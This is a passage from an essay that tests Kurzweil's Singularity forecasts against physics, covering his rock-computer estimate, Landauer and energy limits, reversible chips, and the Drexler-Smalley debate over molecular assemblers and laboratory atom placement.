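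The forecasters' motives don't make their forecasts false. Whether a nanobot can work in a capillary depends on chemistry and blood flow, not on whether Kurzweil wants it to. People prayed for centuries to be freed from smallpox, and vaccination eventually eradicated it. Critics have motives too, and Jones's description of himself as "a miserable git" doesn't refute his criticisms.

A forecaster's motive matters when readers have to rely on his judgement. Kurzweil's date depends on his guess that transforming society takes a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He was born in 1948 and hopes to live to see the event, and the number he chose puts it when he would be 97. That is a reason to examine the guess, which was already weak without considering his motive. Kelly once proposed a general law that people predict wonderful technologies for just before their own deaths, but Stuart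 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found no such pattern when they tested it against a collection of AI predictions in 2012.

Jones's charge that transhumanists think technology follows a fixed course is partly about motive and partly about fact. Prisco (2015), in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*, dismisses the charge as a tired straw man, and Prisco is probably right about many in the movement. The charge fits Kurzweil better. He writes that only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop the forces behind technical progress, and he compares regulation to stones in a stream.

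Other objections concern value, and would matter most if the forecasts came true. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans could either fade away after starting digital intelligence or work out how to merge with it. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) discusses Altman's views in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, and argues that minds uploaded to computers would share memories so freely that the boundaries between them would dissolve. On this view, they would be a new species, and the merger would be another way for humans to be replaced. Torres also asks who would own the computers, and expects the rich to keep everyone else out.

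Kurzweil answers the worry that only the rich will benefit by arguing that information technology soon becomes almost free. The price of mobile phones supports him, but people could still depend on cheap technology that they don't own. If most of a person's thinking took place in somebody else's data centre, the data centre's owner could change it or switch it off.

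## Whether the atoms of a rock could be made to compute

Kurzweil's most concrete evidence that matter has computing power to spare is an ordinary stone. In a passage of his 2005 book headed "How Smart Is a Rock?", Kurzweil points out that the 10^25 or so atoms in a kilogram of rock are never still. They vibrate, share electrons, change their spins and generate rapidly varying electromagnetic fields. He credits the rock with at least 10^27 bits of memory, each of which changes at least 10^15 times a second, and multiplies:

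10^27 bits × 10^15 changes per bit per second = 10^42 calculations per second

The rock needs no power supply to do this, and it doesn't get warm. In his account, its only fault as a computer is that its atoms are arranged more or less at random. If engineers organised them purposefully, they would have a computer that stayed cool and consumed no energy. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) cites the programmer Robert Bradbury's estimate that a computer built around a star would need 10^26 watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output, to perform the same 10^42 operations per second.

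### Whether a rock already computes

Some scientists would say that a rock is already computing. Konrad Zuse, the German engineer who built one of the first programmable computers, proposed in his 1969 book *Calculating Space* that something like a cellular automaton is computing the whole universe. Fredkin worked for decades on a version with reversible rules. Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that almost any natural process that isn't obviously simple is as sophisticated a computation as any other. Lloyd, who writes with Reilly in *Natural Intelligence* (2025) that "The universe computes," holds that particles carry information in their states and process it whenever they interact, with no need for a hidden automaton.

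If every physical change can count as computing, the total depends on which changes are counted. Lloyd and Reilly count the making or breaking of a chemical bond as one operation if it has a biological function. By this count, a human body performs 10^20 to 10^22 operations a second, about as many as all the world's computers. They put the brain's share at around 10^19 if each molecule of neurotransmitter that binds to a receptor counts as an operation. For the same thinking, the figure falls to between 10^15 and 10^18 if only the firing of a neuron or synapse counts, and to a few trillion if only the information in the neurons' pulses does. Nobody could use a human body to do the work of the world's data centres, so the number of physical changes in an object is a poor guide to how much useful computing it can do.

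The philosopher John Searle used the idea that everything computes to argue that computation is something observers read into things, not a feature of physics. In a 1990 lecture, he claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of movements among its molecules must have the same structure as the program.

Hilary Putnam, another philosopher, had worked out a step-by-step version two years earlier. For example, a machine might alternate between two states, A and B, once a second. A rock's atoms never return to exactly the same arrangement, so over six seconds someone can label the arrangements of the first, third and fifth seconds A and the other three B. Under these labels the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, A, B, just as the machine would. The method works for a run of any program, provided that somebody already knows what the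 program does and writes the labels afterwards.

David Chalmers replied to this argument in a 1996 paper, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* A program also determines what would have happened from a different starting point, and labels for six seconds of a rock's history do not show that. Chalmers found that requiring an object to match those other outcomes was too weak on its own, because any object with a reliable clock and a dial can do so for every program that takes no input. He therefore also required each separate part of the program's state, such as each bit in memory, to correspond to its own part of the object. Those physical parts must affect one another as the program requires, whatever combination of values they start with. A program with only 100 bits has about 10^30 such combinations. A rock may meet this standard for some trivial computation, but it has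 no realistic chance of meeting it for a word processor such as WordStar.

In *Physical Computation* (2015), Gualtiero Piccinini defines a computer more strictly, as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate states according to a rule. Such a mechanism can get the answer wrong, as when a calculator malfunctions and shows 5 for 2 + 2. The atoms of a rock have no function and so can't malfunction, which means they aren't a computer by his definition.

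Kurzweil can accept most of this. He calls the rock's activity computation, "even if not very meaningfully organized", and rates its usefulness very low. A person can use a stone to compute how long a fall takes by dropping it from a known height. Kurzweil counts that as perhaps one calculation per second, which is 10^-42 of the stone's capacity. A brain of similar mass uses 10^-26. His argument is about the unused capacity, so Searle's wall is no objection to it. Piccinini's point about mistakes is a stronger objection, because the rock's freedom from error is one reason it stays cool.

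### How much change a rock has energy for

Simple arithmetic with textbook values for quartz, a common mineral, gives a rough check on the sum. Neither Kurzweil's book nor Lloyd's paper includes this arithmetic.

Kurzweil's number of atoms is about right, but his number of bits is too high. He bases it on the claim that researchers at the University of Oklahoma stored 1,024 bits in a molecule with 19 hydrogen atoms, which is more than 50 bits per atom. The researchers used the spins of the hydrogen nuclei, and each spin has two states, so one molecule can hold 19 bits this way. The 1,024 bits were in the combined signal from an enormous number of identical molecules. Entropy gives a better count for the rock. A kilogram of quartz at room temperature has an entropy of about 690 joules per kelvin, which corresponds to 7 × 10^25 bits, or two to three per atom.

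The rate of change is a bigger problem. Atoms in a solid vibrate only about 10^13 times a second, so changes at 10^15 a second would have to come from electrons. Most electrons in a cool rock are in their lowest available energy states, and a system in its lowest energy state doesn't change in any way that could turn a 0 into a 1. What can change is limited by the energy above that minimum, as the Margolus-Levitin bound requires. For a kilogram of quartz at room temperature this energy is its heat, about 1.15 × 10^5 joules, which allows

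2E/πħ ≈ 7 × 10^38 changes per second

That is about 1,400 times fewer than Kurzweil's figure. Stephen Jordan designed a quantum computer that performs many logical steps with few distinguishable changes. His design doesn't justify Kurzweil's figure, because Kurzweil counts the changes themselves and because a stone's natural motion is nothing like the carefully prepared wave Jordan uses.

Engineers could supply more energy, but 10^42 changes per second would take at least 1.7 × 10^8 joules in one kilogram of matter. That is as much energy as 40 kilograms of TNT release, and more than five times what is needed to separate quartz into individual atoms. Lloyd's more cautious figure for ordinary matter, 10^40 operations per second with one bit per nucleus, would take about 1.7 × 10^6 joules. That is fourteen times the heat in the rock but only a twentieth of the energy needed to pull it apart.

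### Heat from mistakes

The rock stays cool because it is in equilibrium with its surroundings. Its atoms move at random among an immense number of arrangements, in no required order. A computation depends on which arrangement comes next, so the same random motion would constantly cause errors in a computer.

Before the computer could start, its builders would have to put its atoms in a known state by removing all the disorder in the rock. By Landauer's principle, erasing 7 × 10^25 bits at room temperature releases at least 2 × 10^5 joules, about what a laptop battery holds. The builders would need to do this only once.

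Kurzweil relies on reversible computing to keep energy use low. He quotes Fredkin's remark that a supercomputer running a weather simulation all day need not give off any energy, however much computing it does. Fredkin also designed logic gates that perform the reversals as they go, so that programmers could keep writing software in the usual way. Kurzweil acknowledges that a computer would still release heat when it outputs an answer or corrects an error, since correcting an error erases a bit. But most programs do far more computing than the length of their answers would suggest, and he says that errors are generally rare. Even with an error in one of every 10^10 operations, he says, the energy requirement would fall by a factor of 10^10.

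He doesn't go on to multiply. At 10^42 operations per second, one error in 10^10 means 10^32 errors per second. Erasing one bit for each at room temperature releases

10^32 × 2.9 × 10^-21 joules ≈ 3 × 10^11 watts

in a computer the size of a one-litre carton. This is more than five times the electrical power that all the world's data centres used in 2025, which Gurses puts at 55 billion watts on average. It would supply enough energy to break a kilogram of quartz into separate atoms in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

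One bit per error is too low an estimate. To correct an error, the computer must also find out which operation failed, which brings the total to about 35 bits per error when one operation in ten billion fails. The minimum power is then about 10^13 watts, roughly half of all the power humanity uses. To stay below 100 watts, the computer could make at most one error in 3 × 10^19 operations if each error takes only one bit, or one in 2 × 10^21 if it must also locate each error.

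Such low error rates may be possible. Thermal noise disturbs a bit less often as the energy barrier around it rises, and Gurses gives the barrier needed for N operations without a thermal error as about kT ln N. That is 23 kT for 10^10 operations and 45 kT for 3 × 10^19, so roughly doubling the barrier makes thermal errors three billion times rarer. A reversible computer also doesn't have to release the barrier's energy as heat each time a bit changes.

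Ordinary chips are already this reliable. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip performs more than 10^19 switches a second, and it can run for hours without a wrong result. But each switch moves thousands of electrons and turns nearly all their energy into heat. Machines that use single atoms as bits make many more mistakes. In 2025 physicists at Oxford reported a record low of one error in 6.7 million operations on a single calcium ion. Kurzweil's computer would have to be trillions of times more reliable than that. Its bits would also have to be as small as the ion, with no room around them for the lasers and electrodes that control the ion.

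### How close experiments have come to the Landauer limit

Physicists have tested the limit with very simple memories. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues in France used a laser to hold a microscopic glass bead in water so that it could settle in either of two places. They erased this one-bit memory by lowering the barrier between the two places and pushing the bead towards one of them. The average heat released approached kT ln 2 as they erased the bit more slowly, and the slowest erasures took tens of seconds.

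A more recent memory is much faster and could form part of a chip. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. A magnetic field passes through such a superconductor in tiny whirlpools of current called vortices, which defects in the film hold in place. The researchers looked for a vortex with two neighbouring resting places and used an alternating current to push it back and forth between them. A magnetic sensor on a sharp tip tracked movements of less than a nanometre. If the vortex lags behind the force, the force does work on it that ends up as heat. In the best case, this work was four times the Landauer limit for each full cycle. An earlier experiment had put the energy needed to move a vortex at about 4 × 10^-19 joules, more than 2,000 times as much.

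In this experiment the vortex moved back and forth, and the steady push doesn't erase anything. Fridman and colleagues simulated the erasure and found it would take less than ten times the limit. Of the vortices they compared, the one that needed the least work needed about ten times as much when they drove it at 100,000 cycles a second instead of 300.

Gurses notes that cooling a memory on Earth can't bring the total energy per erased bit below the Landauer limit for the temperature of the room. The limit at 4.2 kelvin is about 70 times lower than at room temperature, but a refrigerator has to use energy to pump the heat out into the warm room.

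### How far ordinary chips are from the limit

A fast logic gate in 2023 used about 6.5 × 10^-16 joules per switch, according to the industry figure that Gurses adopts, which is 230,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. Published values range from 11,000 times the limit for the smallest transistor alone to about a million times for a practical circuit with its wiring. ENIAC, the American computer of 1945, used about 0.9 joules for each bit of its results, so engineers have already come most of the way to the limit, measured in powers of ten. Gurses calculates that the energy per logic operation has fallen by nearly twelve powers of ten since 1950, and that only about five of these came from making the parts smaller.

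Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much further ordinary transistor circuits can go. A transistor needs a barrier well above the Landauer limit to switch reliably, so they allowed between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch. They assumed that multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes between 30 and 3,000 switches. Each switch also charges a short piece of wire. They expected this cost to fall as wires get shorter and voltages drop from about 0.7 volts towards 0.1, and they allowed for up to a tenfold cut in the capacitance of a given length of wire, which is the charge it takes up per volt. Leakage of current through idle transistors turned out to be too small to matter. (They print the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but their ranges are too wide for this to change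 the result.)

They drew values at random from these ranges many times and got a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, give or take a factor of five. That is about 207 times as efficient as the H100. If an operation takes 300 switches, the middle of their range, each switch would still release about 7 × 10^-19 joules, about 250 times the Landauer limit.

In June 2026 IBM presented a chip made with what it calls a sub-1-nanometre process, which stacks transistors on top of one another. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that the chip is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than the 2-nanometre chip IBM showed in 2021. Gaining a factor of 207 would take about ten improvements of that size. Ho and colleagues cite a faster pace for graphics processors, whose efficiency had been doubling every 2.7 years. At that pace chips would reach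 the limit in about 2044.

The table shows how many operations a computer could perform on 100 watts, which is about as much heat as a litre-sized machine could lose with ordinary cooling.

| Device | Heat per operation (joules) | Operations per second on 100 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Fast logic gate, 2023 | 6.5 × 10^-16 | 1.5 × 10^17 |
| Ordinary transistor at the limit Ho and colleagues estimate | 7 × 10^-19 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
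| Any device that erases one bit per operation at the Landauer limit | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| Kurzweil's rock | 10^-40 | 10^42 |

Heat also affects Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. He expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If each calculation erased one bit at the room-temperature Landauer limit, that computer would draw 290 kilowatts. At the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that Ho and colleagues assume, the electricity would cost more than the computer within a day and a half. With the best ordinary transistors, the computer would draw about 70 megawatts. His 2045 forecast therefore seems to depend on reversible computing or nearly free electricity.

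### Reversible chips

A chip stores a 1 by charging a small stretch of wire, which has a capacitance C, to a voltage V. An ordinary chip does this suddenly and wastes ½CV² as heat. When it clears the bit, it dumps the charge and wastes another ½CV². Engineers can avoid much of this loss by raising the voltage gradually and then letting the charge flow back into the power supply, a method they call adiabatic switching. If the charge flows through a resistance R over a time t much longer than RC, the loss is about

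E = (RC/t) × CV²

so charging the wire ten times more slowly wastes a tenth as much.

The method works only with reversible logic. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing such circuits, explains that a circuit can return charge to the supply only by undoing the computation that moved it. A step that discards information therefore wastes energy on the order of CV², so the Landauer limit, which is thousands of times smaller, is irrelevant in practice. Correcting an error also discards information. If erasing each error in Kurzweil's computer took as much energy as it does in a 2023 gate, the computer would release more than 200,000 times the 3 × 10^11 watts calculated above.

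Engineers have been building adiabatic chips since the 1990s. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that made test chips. Many worked as expected, but none became complex enough to sell. He blames mainly the power supply. The chip takes in and returns about as much current as an ordinary chip would use. An inductor, a coil that stores energy in a magnetic field, usually holds the returned energy between cycles, but the coil's own losses cancel out the energy saved. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors that store the energy in the motion of the electrons. He calculates that one layer of them could power a chip that controls a quantum computer at 4 kelvin, but that a top AI processor would need hundreds of layers.

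The best measured result so far comes from Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire that has its energy-recycling power supply on the chip. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025 it drew around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder, which fits a saving of 30 per cent, and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. The chip ran at 500 million cycles a second. Kahn (2025) reports that in May the company said early tests of its components suggested a saving of half.

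A 30 per cent saving is less than IBM expects from its new manufacturing process, and Vaire built very simple circuits using an older 22-nanometre process. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the engineers had put more effort into the power supply than the logic, and that a second chip would aim for competitive performance. Vaire expects all computation to be reversible in 15 years, but by November 2026 its website listed no measurements from a second chip. DeBenedictis told Science News that the company was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but had a challenge ahead.

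Vaire plans to make up for slow chips by using more of them. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts the energy by a factor of four. This refers to energy per second, since the chip performs half as many operations and each takes half as much energy. Two such chips do the work of one fast chip for half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that AI suits this approach because its computations already run on many processors in parallel, and that cooler chips can sit closer together.

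A kilogram of rock has a fixed number of atoms, so anyone turning it into a computer couldn't add more to make up for lost speed. At the full 10^15 changes per bit per second, each change would involve at least 1.7 × 10^-19 joules. The whole machine would stay under 100 watts only if no more than about six parts in 10^22 of that energy escaped as heat. The best superconducting cavities, which only store microwaves, lose more than one part in 10^11 of their energy in each oscillation.

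The rule for adiabatic circuits gives a rough idea of what a slower machine could do. Suppose that each atom holds one bit, that a change at top speed wastes all its energy, and that the waste per change falls in proportion to the speed. The computer would then stay under 100 watts if each bit changed about 250,000 times a second, and it would perform around 2 × 10^30 operations per second. Even one error in 10^10 would add only about 25 watts on the strict count. By Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, this speed is more than ten thousand times the capacity of all living humans. It is also several hundred billion times less than he expects from a cool kilogram, and his figure of 10^69 for the solar system in 2100 would shrink by the same factor.

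## Whether machines can be built atom by atom, or smaller than atoms

Turning a rock into a computer means putting its atoms in chosen places. Eric Drexler described a way to do this in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. He started from a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman said he saw nothing in the principles of physics to rule out manoeuvring things atom by atom. Scientists still disagree about whether Drexler's machines could work. Machines with parts smaller than atoms face a more basic problem, because nobody knows of a suitable material for them.

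### How an assembler would work

Chemists normally let molecules collide at random in a liquid and rely on the molecules' shapes and charges to bring about the right reaction. Drexler would instead fix a reactive molecule to the end of a tiny arm and press it against the spot where it should bond. He calls this mechanosynthesis, and a machine that does it under computer control an assembler.

One of the simplest tools would remove a single hydrogen atom from a diamond surface. Hydrogen normally covers the surface and stops it from reacting, so an assembler has to clear a spot before it can add anything. The tool's tip ends in a carbon atom with one free bond, which holds hydrogen more tightly than the diamond does. By standard figures for these kinds of bond, pulling the hydrogen off the diamond takes about 4.2 electronvolts, and joining it to the tip releases about 5.7. The difference is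 nearly sixty times the thermal energy kT at room temperature, so the atom moves to the tip and almost never returns. To add carbon, another tool would push a reactive carbon group into a bond on the workpiece. It would then twist a quarter turn to break one of the two bonds between the group and the tool, and pull to break the other.

Kurzweil says an assembler's arm also has to work in a near vacuum behind diamond walls, because a stray molecule could react with the tip. He says the system needs a central store to broadcast the same instructions to trillions of arms, and cutting off the broadcast would stop them from making more of themselves. Drexler estimated that manufacturing would cost 10 to 50 cents a kilogram for both clothes and supercomputers.

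An enormous number of arms is needed because atoms are so small. Drexler expects one arm to carry out about a million steps a second. If each step adds an atom, a single arm would need 19 billion years to make 12 grams of diamond, while a trillion arms would need a week. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes an arm 100 nanometres long, with a few million atoms and roughly 100 moving parts. Trillions of these would fit into a few cubic millimetres.

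### A computer made of sliding rods

Drexler designed a mechanical computer because its behaviour is easier to calculate than that of electrons in very small wires. Rods about a nanometre wide slide in channels and cross one another at right angles. Each rod represents a bit by either sliding forward or staying put. A knob on one rod can block a knob on a crossing rod and stop that rod from moving, so the first rod controls the second much as one transistor controls another. After each calculation the rods that hold intermediate results spring back to their starting positions, which makes this part of the computation reversible.

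Each crossing, or "lock", takes up 16 cubic nanometres and can switch ten billion times a second. Kurzweil estimates that a cubic centimetre of this machinery, containing a trillion processors, could perform 10^21 calculations per second, enough for 100,000 human brains.

It would also get very hot. Drexler calculated in *Nanosystems* that such a computer could carry out about 10^16 instructions per second for each watt. At full speed the cubic centimetre would therefore give off 100 kilowatts, as much as fifty electric kettles, and he proposed cooling it by pumping coolant through fine branching pipes. On 100 watts it would run at a thousandth of that speed. Even at full speed, a kilogram of rod computers would fall short of Kurzweil's 10^42 calculations per second by a factor of more than 10^18. A working assembler might therefore transform manufacturing without achieving most of the inward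 growth that Kurzweil predicts.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), he asked how soon Drexler's robots would appear, and the magazine printed his answer as "never". He reasoned that when two molecules react, five to fifteen atoms near the site move at once, so an assembler would need a separate finger to control each one. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into a space about a nanometre across. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off in the right place.

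Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. A ribosome, the machine in living cells that joins amino acids into proteins, works without them. It holds two molecules in the right position, and the bonds within each molecule keep its other atoms in place. Ribosomes therefore show that Smalley's objection about fat and sticky fingers doesn't rule out all precise construction, but they don't settle whether an arm in a vacuum could build diamond as precisely as a ribosome builds protein.

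That became the subject of four letters in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Nanotechnology*. Drexler's opening letter based its case on ribosomes and enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions in cells). Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he wrote that enzymes work only in water, and that biology can't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or copper. He concluded that Drexler's machine either was a water-based form of life, with all of life's limitations, or relied on "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries".

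Drexler answered that conveyors would bring molecules to the arms in his factory, which would contain no enzymes, living cells or swarms of roaming robots. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would serve the same purpose as an enzyme's surroundings. The machine would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were meant to meet. For well-chosen molecules, he expected a million steps a second, performed as reliably as a computer's switches operate.

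Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, but most often the wrong one. To get the right one, the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and a robot arm controls only a few of those dimensions. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He also took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as implicit agreement, which doesn't follow.

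Smalley was wrong about water. Alexander Klibanov of MIT had shown in 1984 that enzymes can work in other liquids, and Kurzweil quotes Klibanov as saying that hundreds and perhaps thousands of papers had followed. In a letter of June 2004, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he knew of scientists who accepted Smalley's conclusions but none who would endorse this argument for them. Smalley's point about the short list is a much better objection. Drexler had calculations for some reactions but no machine that performed them, and only experiments can show how long the list is.

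### Thermal motion, stickiness and water

Richard Jones, the physicist who wrote *Against Transhumanism*, objects to the mechanical side of the proposal. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), he considers the popular picture of a tiny submarine in a blood vessel. An ordinary submarine coasts a long way after its engine stops, but one as small as a bacterium would stop within less than the width of an atom, because at that size the water's viscosity overwhelms its inertia. Water molecules would also batter the tiny submarine from all sides and make its parts flex, and it would probably stick to the first surface it touched.

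Living cells use both the stickiness and the collisions. Molecules that fit together stick to one another, and proteins do mechanical work by changing shape. Jones thinks Drexler's rigid machines work "against the grain" of the nanoscale world and are the least likely route to sophisticated machines of that size, though he doesn't think they contradict any law of physics.

A short calculation shows how much thermal motion matters. If an arm resists sideways pushes with stiffness s, random thermal motion displaces its tip by a typical distance of

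x = √(kT/s)

At room temperature and a stiffness of 20 newtons per metre, x is about 0.014 nanometres. Neighbouring sites on one common diamond surface are 0.25 nanometres apart. The tip would have to stray half that distance to hit the wrong site, which would happen less than once in 10^17 tries. With a stiffness of 1 newton per metre, it would happen about once in twenty tries. Drexler wants to use diamond because it is so stiff. A solid diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 30 thick has a stiffness of over 100 newtons per metre, although an arm with joints and gears would be much less stiff. So thermal motion doesn't rule out the design, provided that builders can make parts this stiff that also slide smoothly.

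Jones also has doubts about the parts. His first practical objection in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, is that very small pieces of solid may be unstable. Atoms at a surface have fewer neighbours than atoms inside, so they tend to rearrange, and in a gear a few nanometres wide a large share of the atoms are at the surface. A bare speck of diamond this small can form a graphite-like shell.

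Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who work on Drexler's approach, replied to another of Jones's articles in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (Freitas and Merkle, 2008). They called his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". They argued that a coat of hydrogen would stabilise the diamond, sealed housings would keep water out, and their motors wouldn't depend on thermal noise. A contributor to the online discussion *The hard limits of hard nanotech* adds that adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms with the structure of diamond, is stable and doesn't turn into graphite. He also notes that scanning probe microscopes, which move a very sharp tip over a surface, have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. That is good evidence about thermal noise, but weaker evidence about whether Drexler's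 arm could do the same, because the machine that holds the tip steady is many thousands of times bigger than the arm.

Jones's case is stronger against the nanobots that Kurzweil needs for the merger than against computers built atom by atom. Viscosity and stray water molecules matter a great deal to a robot in the bloodstream, but hardly at all inside a sealed vacuum factory making computers. Stickiness is a problem for both, because every moving part in the factory has to slide past another.

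The National Research Council assessed the idea at the request of the US Congress in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review of the American nanotechnology programme. The committee accepted that theorists could calculate what such manufacturing systems might do. But it found that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions these systems could eventually carry out, or their speed, error rates and efficiency. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory. Each side could find support in the chapter, since the council didn't call the idea impossible or accept Drexler's numbers as a forecast.

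### What laboratories have built

Scanning probe microscopes provide the most direct test of whether people can place atoms. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM used one to drag 35 xenon atoms across very cold nickel to spell the company's name. In 2008 physicists at Osaka took about an hour and a half to write "Si", the symbol for silicon, by swapping single atoms between the tip and the surface at room temperature. This helps Drexler, because the tip picked up atoms and released them, which the "sticky fingers" problem was supposed to prevent.

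Researchers at the University of Alberta came closer still to mechanosynthesis. In 2017 they reported picking up a hydrogen atom on a probe tip and pressing it onto a chosen silicon atom until the two bonded. A year later they used this method to correct mistakes in a 192-bit memory that was stable at room temperature. In 2016 a group at Delft had built a larger memory, of about 8,000 bits, by moving chlorine atoms on copper. It stored 500 times as much data per unit area as the best hard disks of the time, but it had to stay at 77 kelvin, and each 64-bit block took minutes to write.

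Single atoms can also compute. In December 2025 a Sydney company, Silicon Quantum Computing, reported a processor with 11 quantum bits. Nine of them are the nuclei of phosphorus atoms that the company's engineers placed in silicon using a probe microscope. The processor works only near absolute zero, and the equipment that cools and controls it is far larger than the atoms.

Nobody has extended these methods to complicated three-dimensional objects. Scientific American's *Plenty of Room Indeed* warned early on that moving atoms around on a prepared surface "does not immediately confer the power to build complex molecular assemblies". Each success uses one or two elements on a carefully chosen surface, roughly as one would expect from Smalley's short list. In 2008 Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham received a British government grant to test the diamond reactions that Freitas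 and Merkle had proposed. His group flipped pairs of silicon atoms from one tilt to the other by mechanical force alone, but did not build anything out of diamond.

Researchers have built more elaborate structures from DNA. Its strands pair up according to their sequence of bases, so a designer can specify a shape by choosing the sequences, and the pieces assemble themselves in water. In 2018 a group in Munich made a DNA arm 25 nanometres long on a plate 55 nanometres wide, and used computer-controlled electric fields to turn it in thousandths of a second. Another Munich group reported a DNA motor in 2022 that turned at up to 250 revolutions a minute. Thermal motion jostles the rotor, and an alternating electric field makes it more likely to turn one way than the other.

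These machines support Jones's view of how to build in water, because they depend on the random motion that a rigid machine has to resist. The arm supports Drexler on a different point, because a computer can use it to control where a molecule goes, though not with atomic precision. Drexler had also told Smalley in 2003 that engineers would start with machines that assemble themselves in liquid and use those to build stiffer ones.

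Proteins are the other success. Drexler's first paper on the subject, in 1981, proposed designing them as the first molecular tools, but for decades nobody could reliably predict how a new protein would fold. AI has largely solved that problem, and in 2024 three scientists shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures and designing new proteins. One of them, David Baker of the University of Washington, reported in 2025 that his group had used AI to design enzymes from scratch. The best enzyme split its target molecule about as efficiently as a typical natural enzyme acts on its own target, although the molecule was an easy one to split. Crystal structures matched the designs to within a tenth of a nanometre. Baker's group had earlier designed protein axles that fit inside protein rings, but the parts turn at random and nothing yet drives them.

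Here is how fast some of these builders work, next to the arm that Drexler proposes.

| Builder | What it adds | Time for each addition |
|---|---|---|
| Ribosome in a bacterium | One amino acid | About a twentieth of a second |
| Probe microscope in Osaka, 2008 | One atom | Several minutes |
| Artificial molecular machine in Manchester, 2013 | One amino acid, up to three in all | About 12 hours |
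| Drexler's arm (proposed) | One atom or small group | A millionth of a second |

A microscope that places one atom every five minutes would need about forty years to build one of the arms Drexler designed, which has roughly four million atoms, even if somebody knew a reaction for placing each one. The ribosome shows that much faster assembly is possible, but it can use only the parts that cells supply, and it builds chains that then have to fold.

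Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology in the 2020s. Jones writes in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, on Soft Machines, that there has been "close to zero progress" towards Drexler's version, though he calls Drexler "interestingly wrong". Some of Drexler's supporters blame a hostile scientific establishment. One of them, Josh Hall, says that a billion dollars a year for a decade would have been enough. Jones doubts that hostility explains the lack of progress, because American academic quarrels don't constrain laboratories in China, Korea or Europe, and proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a good way to make a career. This is a fair reply to the charge of suppression, but a weaker one to Drexler's own view that the goal needs one large coordinated project, which no country has tried.

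Many people in Silicon Valley expect AI to solve the remaining problems. In *The slow road to digital matter*, Jones argues that AI may not help if Drexler took the wrong lesson from biology. The designed enzymes show that AI can help a great deal once a method works. AI could also search for reactions to add to Smalley's short list, but someone would still have to test each candidate on an instrument that takes minutes to place an atom.

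### Computing with quarks or squeezed matter

Hugo de Garis, who expects machines to succeed humans, wants to build at the scale of the atomic nucleus. The protons and neutrons in a nucleus each contain three quarks, held together by particles called gluons. In *Femtotech* (de Garis, 2016), he asks whether people could use the behaviour of quarks and gluons to compute and build. Quarks carry a kind of charge that physicists call colour, which has three possible values and changes when two quarks exchange a gluon. One colour might stand for 0 and another for 1, and gluons could switch a quark between them. De Garis estimates the gain over nanotechnology at a trillion trillion times. Centauri Dreams reports that he has also proposed "attotech" and "zeptotech" at even smaller scales, and that zeptotech would use force particles that may not exist.

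The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a colleague of his, prefers another route. In *There's Plenty More Room at the Bottom* (2011), Goertzel skips the picometre scale because physicists know of no basic constituents of matter at that size. He hopes instead to use degenerate matter, which is so compressed that only the exclusion principle stops it from shrinking further. This rule of quantum mechanics forbids two identical electrons, protons or neutrons to be in the same state. Goertzel also mentions strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain a third type of quark besides the two in ordinary nuclei. He admits that nobody knows whether any of this would be stable on Earth, and that the calculations are too hard for present methods. He suggests that a slightly superhuman AI might solve them and then build itself a far more powerful computer.

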